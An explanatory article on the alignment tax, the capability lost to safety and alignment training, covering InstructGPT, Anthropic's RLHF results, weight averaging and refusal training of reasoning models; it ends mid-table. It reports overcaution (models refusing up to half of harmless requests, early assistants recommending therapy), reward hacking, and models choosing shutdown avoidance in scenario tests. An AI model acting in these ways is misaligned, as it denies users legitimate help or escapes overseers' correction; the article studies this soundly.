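# The alignment tax: what safety training costs in general capability, and how to read the benchmarks that measure it

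## What the alignment tax is and how it is calculated

The alignment tax is what developers give up by making an AI system aligned, which roughly means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend, instead of leaving it unaligned. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers most often measure lost ability. For example, after a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons, it may score lower on some of the usual tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The measured loss depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline, and the same finished model can show a loss against one baseline and a gain against another.

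The idea of an alignment tax is older than attempts to measure it. EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists as a forerunner a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, whose title states that aligning an advanced AI "adds significant development time". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk in San Francisco by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. (The talk is often dated April 2020, as it is on EA Forum.) Christiano worried that making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants might conflict with making it competent. He thought people could be persuaded or coordinated to accept the tax, or research could reduce it. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on another forum for AI safety, says the real tax probably lies somewhere between zero,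 which would leave no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and a maximum that would make an aligned system useless.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the alignment tax of a very light intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The researchers ran each test with and without the prompt and compared the scores. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the loss hardly depended on model size. The paper headed these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that heavier interventions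 might still reduce capability. It also reported that reformatting the Lambada questions changed the scores by much more than the alignment prompt did, which is a reason for caution with any small tax.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that this tax for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before a model is released. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, three months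 were enough to produce a fairly good model by reusing code and data.

How much tax a developer can bear depends on the situation. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch models easily. A developer could bear a much higher tax when using AI to do alignment research. If that work would cost 1 percent of a new system's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to only 11 percent.

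Usage still varies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "safety tax" for both lost general capability and the complexity of implementing a method, which mixes Leike's first two categories. From here on, "alignment tax" on its own means lost performance, and "safety tax" means the part of that loss caused by training against harmful output.

### Score before minus score after

The usual calculation is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

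alignment tax = Φ(model before; tests) − Φ(model after; tests)

Here Φ is the score on a fixed suite of general tests. A positive result is a loss. A negative result is a negative tax, meaning that the model did better after alignment training than before it. (Some theoretical work defines the tax geometrically instead, through directions in a model's internal representations.)

*Bioalignment* (2026) provides a small example. It describes fine-tuning two language models, which means training the finished models further, to make them view biological systems more favourably. This is an unusual kind of alignment training, but the paper reports scores on five standard tests from before and after it. The Llama model's score went from 62.2 to 62.0 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Its score fell from 75.3 to 72.9 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and rose from 68.4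 to 69.4 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Averaged over all five tests, the tax for this model is between 0.3 and 0.4 of a percentage point. The other model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gained about 0.3 of a point on the same average.

The paper concludes that nothing degraded, because every change was "well within" 2.5 percent of the baseline. That is generous to the ARC-Easy result, which fell by 2.4 points, or about 3 percent of the original score. However, differences of a few tenths of a point in an average need error bars before their signs mean much. The opposite signs also don't show that Qwen models are easier to align, since the Qwen run used less than 3 percent as much training data.

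### Which model is the baseline?

"Before" can mean several things, because developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued with rambling, loosely related web text, while Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the president's name and dates of office.

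Invented scores show how much the measured tax depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a pretrained model averages 60 on a general suite, rises to 68 after instruction tuning, and falls to 65 after safety training. The developer also trains a copy of the instruction-tuned model for as long as the safety training lasted, but on harmless material with no safety content, and this copy scores 66.

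| Baseline | Baseline score | Score after safety training | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Same model, trained equally long on non-safety data | 66 | 65 | 1 |

Each of the three answers is correct for a different question. Measured from the pretrained model, the tax covers everything that happened after pretraining, so a gain from learning to follow instructions can hide a loss from learning to refuse. The pretrained model's score also depends on how hard the tester works to get good answers from it, since it does not behave like an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, but in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included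 a few worked examples.

Measuring the tax from the instruction-tuned model isolates the effect of the later training stage, which is usually what matters to a developer deciding whether to run it. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares models after reinforcement learning with their instruction-tuned starting point on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, and reports a severe tax in one case. Removing individual components from the reward made the tax worse, so its size depended on the reward's design.

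Papers do not always distinguish between the two baselines. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model in their formula, but their experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

The remaining comparison is with a model trained for just as long on other data. It tests whether the safety content itself caused the loss, since any further training shifts a model's parameters and may weaken some abilities. There is good evidence of such drift, though it comes from an experiment in the opposite direction. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on harmless instructions and answers. The resulting drift was enough to disrupt refusal substantially. If harmless data can weaken refusal, it can presumably weaken arithmetic a little too, and a before-and-after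 subtraction would count that loss as a safety tax. The control requires a second training run, which may be why it is much less common than the plain subtraction.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, sensibly concludes from this sort of variation that the measured trade-off is specific to the training and testing protocol used. It recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

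### Converting lost points into computing

A three-point drop on a general benchmark suite is hard to interpret. Leike therefore suggested measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs when answering to match the baseline score. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same request and a scoring method picks the best one.

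In his two examples, the tax is 100 percent if the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match the baseline, and 40 percent (4 × 10 percent) if it needs best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks.

These two figures are calculated differently. The 100 percent for best-of-2 includes only the extra answer, while the 40 percent includes all four answers on the difficult tasks, even the one the model would have written anyway. If 90 out of 100 tasks need one answer each and 10 need four, the model writes 130 answers instead of 100, so the tax is 30 percent when calculated the same way as for best-of-2. In general, the tax is the share of tasks affected multiplied by (n − 1).

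The conversion is attractive because it gives a figure that a company can compare with its computing bill. But it assumes that the right answer is among the samples and that identifying it adds negligible expense. If safety training has removed an ability altogether, resampling can't restore it and the tax has no finite value. A model that flatly refuses a legitimate request poses much the same problem. Leike counted such refusals as a performance tax and noted that standard benchmarks capture them poorly.

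### How the training works

Following the training step by step helps show where capability can be lost. Ouyang and colleagues' recipe is a convenient example because much later work builds on it.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of requests (about 13,000 in this case), and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

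Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model using human judgments of its own answers. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, so nine answers yield 36 pairs. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

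Left to itself, this last step goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward(x, y) − β · log [ π-new(y | x) / π-start(y | x) ]

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the new policy and the starting policy give to that answer. The penalty is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability, and about 0.69 times β if training has doubled it, where β is a number the developer sets. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is why the term is called the KL penalty.

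The penalty protects old abilities only indirectly. It applies to movement in general and does not single out the changes that hurt mathematics or translation, which is why Sun and colleagues class it as a soft constraint. The choice of anchor also limits which abilities it can protect. In InstructGPT, the anchor was the starting policy, the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty could not restore abilities already lost in that earlier stage. InstructGPT's scores on some public tests still fell during RLHF, even with the penalty in place.

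The reward model begins as a language model too. The developer takes a pretrained or fine-tuned model, known as the backbone, removes the final layer that predicts tokens, and puts a small layer in its place that turns the backbone's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). As Lambert shows, writing each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ, makes the probability depend only on the difference between the two scores r:

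P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, the reward model rates both answers as equally likely to be preferred, and the loss is about 0.69. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88 percent for the chosen answer and a loss of 0.13. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes change the parameters most. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 5 is meaningful only relative to another score. The labels are also noisy, since the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

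### A tax on the policy and a tax on the reward model

Safety training can reduce the abilities of both the policy and the reward model. An affected policy writes worse answers, such as code that fails more often or proofs with gaps. An affected reward model, which scores answers rather than writing them, becomes worse at telling good ones from bad ones. For example, its developer may have added thousands of preference pairs in which the chosen answer refuses a dangerous request. Because all of the reward model's scores come from one backbone, training on these pairs can also shrink or reverse the margin between a correct and an incorrect algebra solution. The same subtraction as before gives the tax, with the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly as the score.

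A tax on a policy affects only that policy and whatever developers build from it, but a damaged reward model can pass its fault to every policy trained against it. If the difference between the scores it gives a sound proof and a flawed one falls from 2 to nearly 0, the policy earns almost the same reward for either and has little reason to improve. If the difference turns negative, training pushes the policy towards flawed proofs. Using the same reward model for several policies is normal practice. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of a single size, 6 billion parameters, for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. Askell and colleagues predicted, but did not measure, that a policy's performance would improve "roughly in proportion" to the quality of its preference model, their name for a reward model. Their reasoning is hard to fault, since a policy can learn from a reward only what the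 reward distinguishes.

The reward model's fault does not have to carry over to the policy in full, because the policy has its own abilities from pretraining and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. For problems with checkable answers, developers can also replace the learned score with an automatic check, which makes a reward model's weakness in algebra matter much less. Lambert covers this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where no such check exists, as with medical advice or an essay, the policy depends on the reward model's scores.

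A drop in a policy's score may therefore come from the policy's own training or from a reward model that had already lost the relevant distinction. To separate the two, a developer could train the same policy twice, once with the reward model from before its safety training and once with the one from after, keeping everything else equal. That takes a lot of compute. A check that takes less is to test the reward model by itself on pairs with known labels, as benchmarks such as RewardBench do.

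## The first assistants trained on human feedback

The best-known early measurements of the alignment tax from RLHF come from OpenAI in March 2022 and Anthropic a month later. RLHF lowered the scores of OpenAI's models on several standard tests until the researchers changed the training, but it slightly raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). Scores on four public tests fell clearly after RLHF. SQuADv2 contains questions about a paragraph, including some that the paragraph does not answer. DROP also contains questions about a paragraph, but answering them requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. The fourth test is translation from French to English.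 The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter model with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer or translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Despite the losses on other tests, accuracy rose from 61 to 71 percent on a test of judging whether one statement follows from another.

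The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the model on random passages from GPT-3's original training data, eight for every answer it wrote. They called this version PPO-ptx, after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that adjusts the policy, and it is the version they released under the name InstructGPT. It maximises

average of (reward − KL penalty) + γ · average of log π-new(pretraining text)

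The added term is the ordinary pretraining objective, and γ sets its weight. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any γ of 20 or more reversed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the researchers chose 27.8 for all model sizes. The added pretraining text doubled the training time, but this stage still took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain the largest GPT-3. The contractors who compared answers liked the models about equally with and without this text.

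Raising the KL penalty, a simpler fix, did not work. On the smallest model, the researchers raised β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. In these runs the penalty measured the policy's divergence from the original GPT-3, not from the model after supervised fine-tuning, so a poor choice of reference model can't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the requests in the reinforcement learning data. It does not directly constrain how the model handles a DROP paragraph or a French sentence, whereas random pretraining text covers a much wider range.

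The recovery was also less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. The score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Most of that loss occurs without reinforcement learning, since GPT-3 scored 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT came within 2 points of GPT-3 on the same test, so much of the gap without examples probably comes from the form of the answers rather than the reasoning behind them.

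The size of the tax also depends on how long training lasts. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even with pretraining text mixed into the training data.

People nevertheless preferred the trained models by a wide margin. Contractors favoured answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though, on HellaSwag with worked examples in the prompt, the small model scored 56 percent and the large one 79. The requests used in the comparison came from users of early InstructGPT versions, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on requests that customers had written for GPT-3.

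The preferences and test scores diverge partly because the tests cover a small share of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78 and 79 percent of comparisons, respectively. Customers did not think RLHF had made GPT-3 worse, but a developer who looked only at the benchmark losses would have concluded that it had.

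These losses were an alignment tax but not a safety tax, because they came from training the model to be helpful, without any training to refuse. The contractors who labelled the training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the finished model usually complied with harmful requests. In one published sample, it gives tips for shoplifting.

### Anthropic's seven sizes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) included training against harm. They used seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They tested the models on MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA (general trivia), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and the easy and challenge sets of ARC.

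Without worked examples in the prompt, the small models lost ability on average, severely in some cases, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before. The researchers put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion parameters. For large models, their answer to whether alignment training compromises ability was "an almost-categorical no". They mixed no pretraining text into the training, and their KL penalty was so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

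The same pattern appeared in programming. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models they had already fine-tuned on Python code, using conversations that contained almost no code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the small models got worse and the large ones got better. However, the gains were modest, and the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt contained a few examples. This suggests that RLHF mostly made an existing ability easier to draw on.

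The dividing line between small and large models may not generalise. Nearly all of the feedback concerned answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from judgments of text quite unlike their own. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this might have contributed to the small models' losses. The multiple-choice format also helped large models and hurt small ones, regardless of alignment training.

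OpenAI's figures are a stronger reason for doubt. With worked examples in the prompt and no pretraining text mixed into training, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more than either smaller model on all four tests in the table above. On SQuADv2 it lost 17.8 points, while the smallest model lost 10.8 and the middle one 10.0. The two companies' methods differed in several ways, including OpenAI's use of supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, and nobody ran an experiment to show which difference mattered. Size can't have been the only factor, since OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's.

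### Helpful and harmless training in one mixture

Anthropic's result does not isolate the effect of safety training either. In about 96,000 of the main dataset's comparisons, crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) picked the more helpful answer. In about 44,000 others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic trained a single reward model on both sets, then used it to train the models that were benchmarked. A gain from the helpfulness data could therefore have hidden a loss from the harmlessness data.

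Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4 percent in the 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5 percent in the largest. This drop is closer to a safety tax than the headline benchmark scores are, but it measures how well a model judges helpfulness, not its ability in mathematics or programming.

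The conflict also showed in the policies. Some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. According to the researchers, refusing is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score, so training pushed that score to its limit while helpfulness lagged. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness requests.

Some of the performance loss probably came from how the researchers had collected the data. Because crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer at each turn, conversations drifted towards bad behaviour, and the model rarely saw a skilful response to a harmful request, such as an explanation of what was wrong with the request. The researchers planned to ask for the best response instead, but they expected some real conflict to remain, writing that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

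### Averaging the weights before and after training

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a pronounced tax for OpenLLaMA-3B, a small, openly available model with 3 billion parameters. This result fits Anthropic's finding. The paper also compares a wide range of methods for reducing the tax.

The comparison plots alignment reward against retained ability. Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they protect old abilities, and changing it moves the model along a curve on this plot. A point is on the Pareto front if no other available point is better on one axis without being worse on the other. The best method is the one with the outermost front, because that method keeps the most ability at any given level of reward.

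The method that did best was very simple. It takes the model's weights (its parameters) from before and after RLHF and averages them:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ-before + α · θ-after

Here θ stands for all the weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the model from before RLHF, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, α = 0.4 sets it to 0.24. The developer can try several values of α without further training and pick the preferred balance.

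If a developer sent a random 40 percent of requests to the trained model and the rest to the old one, the average scores would fall exactly 40 percent of the way along a straight line from the old model's scores to the trained model's. A smooth curve between the two models is therefore not enough to show that averaging their weights helps. Averaging is useful to the extent that it beats that line, producing a model that keeps most of the reward and most of the old ability.

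*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* attributes the benefit of averaging to a greater diversity of features, the patterns that a layer of the network responds to. In some layers, the old tasks and the new training rely on overlapping features. Roughly, the models from before and after RLHF have somewhat different versions of these features, and the averaged layer can use both. Averaging different parts of the network produced very different trade-offs, so the paper also proposes Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which looks for a separate mixing ratio for each part instead of using one α throughout.

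Averaging has a practical advantage over OpenAI's repair for anyone who fine-tunes another organisation's model, because it requires the old weights but not the original pretraining data. However, the evidence for it covers a narrower range of model sizes. The paper extends its results to Mistral-7B, which is still below Anthropic's dividing line of 10 billion parameters. It scored that model's alignment using an open-source preference model and GPT-4, and people might have judged the answers differently.

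### The case for a negative tax

Anthropic's result also encouraged the bolder claim that alignment can make AI systems more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, argues for it at length. The essay starts from the view that the commercial push towards more powerful AI is too strong to stop. It reasons that even a company indifferent to safety would have a reason to use a safety method that improved capability. Ideally, the method would remove the danger and improve performance so much that no serious competitor could leave it out.

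The essay's main example is RLHF, which alignment researchers developed and which made models less toxic. Every leading company adopted it, probably because customers wanted the result rather than out of concern about catastrophe. The essay notes that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its pretrained version, the opposite of what a positive alignment tax would predict. It also cites process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning rather than only for its final answer, as a method that improves both safety and ability. According to the essay, developers may still have to trade some performance for safety, but a good method would improve all the combinations available to them.

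Readers objected in the comments that this lumps together two kinds of training, since people who judge answers for RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. One commenter argued that rewarding only helpfulness would have produced a model at least as capable, and perhaps more so, since users often complain about refusals. On this view, refusal training reduces the capability gained from helpfulness training. A defender of the essay replied that counting refusals as a lack of capability "might be a stretch", because GPT-4 differs from its pretrained version in much more than what it refuses to do.

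The two sides mostly use different baselines. An RLHF assistant is usually much more useful than a pretrained model, so by that comparison the tax is negative. Those who object compare the RLHF assistant with one trained only to be helpful, and the little evidence on that comparison favours their view. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model, and crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone preferred the one without harmlessness training. The crowdworkers were judging usefulness, so a full answer would need both models' scores on the same tests of ability.

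In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considered InstructGPT's performance tax "quite significantly negative" for usability, meaning that alignment training had made the model more usable. But he warned that the preference figures left out content restrictions and refusals of legitimate requests. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those two became more widely used, though he pointed out that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

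Another commenter on the essay argued that alignment work carries a positive tax, even if it improves the model, when the company could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. A further reply was that even if today's methods have a negative tax and alignment work makes AI more useful on average, a safe transformative system may still be harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay's side conceded this, and it seems right. The evidence from RLHF concerns assistants that people can test and correct, so we can learn little from it about the relative difficulty of building safe and dangerous versions of much more powerful systems.

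### Alignment during pretraining

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistants both received their alignment training after pretraining. In 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* tested an earlier intervention. Its language models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material in a stage called midtraining. For one version, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of artificial documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act well.

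The researchers then described scenarios to the models and asked them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the added documents. The documents covered similar scenarios, but the rate also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on questions from separate sources for which the researchers had written no documents. This suggests that the improvement was not only memorisation. After identical instruction tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was still 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the other.

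The loss in ability was at most 4 percentage points, averaged over seven common benchmarks. The comparison is unusually clean because the baseline model went through the same stages on almost the same amount of text, which makes it close to the control described earlier, a model trained equally long on other material. The researchers call the tax minimal, and it may well be acceptable for such a large change in behaviour. Still, a 4-point drop in the average would be noticeable for a company whose competitors sell similar models.

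The result is also evidence about the negative tax. The added documents taught the models how an AI should behave and contained little that would make them better at following instructions. The paper reports a small loss in capability and no gain, as the reply to the essay would predict. But the models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is in the range where Anthropic found losses, so their size could be part of the reason. A larger model could be tested without training it from scratch, because adding the documents only during midtraining, the last 10 percent or so of the run, produced most of the improvement in alignment.

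## Safety training of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first large one, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These models' scores in mathematics and science depend on long chains of thought, so safety training might lower the scores by teaching the model to stop reasoning early, a kind of loss that InstructGPT could not have.

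Most later work on this problem builds on an experiment in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The experiment followed a simplified, two-stage version of DeepSeek's training. Reasoning training teaches a model that already follows instructions to think at length, and safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for safety training, but Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

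### Two safety datasets and two very different losses

For the first stage, the researchers downloaded a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, which others had made from the instruction-tuned Qwen-32B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned it separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and safe responses, going through each set five times.

The responses in SafeChain, written by a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, include reasoning. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the response covers why someone might ask, what the law says and how to decline politely before declining. Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal themselves. Every example in it has the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal.

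They measured reasoning on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics contest), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems). For the harmful score, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. The score is the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful, so lower is better.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
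|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Reasoning training made the model much more accurate but also raised its harmful score from 16.70 to 60.40. Safety training then lowered average accuracy from 63.40 by 7.09 percentage points with SafeChain and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal, which are relative drops of 11 and 49 percent. The paper reports the point drops with a percent sign, but the scores show that they are percentage points.

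The measured tax depends on the baseline here too. Compared with Qwen-32B-Instruct, the SafeChain version is about 15.5 points more accurate, which would count as a negative tax. The DirectRefusal version is 8.3 points less accurate, so training on those 1,000 examples removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added.

SafeChain's loss could be chance, because its 10-point drop on AIME amounts to only three problems. DirectRefusal's loss is far too large to be chance, since the model solved 214 fewer problems on MATH500 alone.

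Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time testing reasoning only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both. SafeChain lowered it by 8 points in LIMO-32B, whose harmful score did not improve (29.50 before, 30.50 after). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1 point and the harmful score from 50.70 to 42.10. The researchers guessed that this model lost so little accuracy because SafeChain's responses, written by a related DeepSeek model, were close to how it already reasoned. Much of the later work tests that guess.

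### Refusing and thinking less

The experiment shows that fine-tuning on these datasets lowers accuracy, but it can't show that learning to refuse is the cause, because the datasets also train other behavior. In DirectRefusal, the thinking always ends after one six-word sentence. Neither set of 1,000 examples includes an ordinary question that the model should think through and answer. Five passes through DirectRefusal train the model 5,000 times to stop thinking after one sentence, and it may well do the same on a geometry problem.

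SafeChain avoids the fixed sentence, but comparing the two datasets does not isolate that difference, because their responses also differ in length, style and author, and their questions come from different collections. DirectRefusal's questions come from a dataset derived from BeaverTails, which also supplied the test questions, so its harmful score of 0.80 may slightly overstate its safety.

One published example suggests that SafeChain shortened the model's thinking too. When asked for a particular Spanish swear word, a question the researchers count as harmful, s1.1-32B reasoned at length and found the word. After SafeChain training, the model thought for less time and, instead of refusing, wrongly concluded that no such word existed. The lengths of the models' reasoning on the mathematics problems would be much better evidence than this single case.

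A direct control would train s1.1-32B for five passes on 1,000 harmless questions, each with a fixed thought such as "I can answer this directly" and a short, correct answer. If accuracy again fell by about 30 points, refusal would explain little of the loss. A second control would keep DirectRefusal's questions and refusals but add reasoning of normal length, written by s1.1-32B. If accuracy then stayed about the same as before training, short or unfamiliar thinking would be the likely cause of the original loss. Huang and colleagues ran neither control, although training on DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight high-end processors.

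Other evidence suggests that the same refusals need not be so damaging. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller reasoning models on DirectRefusal and averaged each model's accuracy over four tests. The average changed by less than 2 points for three of the models, one of which improved, and fell by 4.7 points for the fourth.

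However, the safety training also seems to have had less effect on these models. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, their rate of harmful responses fell by only 5 to 20 percentage points. They also became very prone to over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. On XSTest, which tests for this, they refused 32 to 50 percent of harmless requests, up from about 1 percent. DirectRefusal therefore made the models substantially less useful even where their reasoning scores barely moved.

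### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess about familiar text directly. (*Safety Tax*'s first author also worked on this paper.) Before safety training, they had the target model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data in the usual way.

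Besides DirectRefusal, they used two datasets with written reasoning. The reasoning in STAR-1 is based on explicit safety policies, while the reasoning in R1-ACT follows a fixed sequence of understanding the request, judging its harmfulness and working out a response. In the table, the reasoning score is the average over four tests, and the safety score is the average percentage of safe responses on three tests of harmful requests.

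| Model and dataset | Reasoning before | Reasoning after, original data | Reasoning after, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

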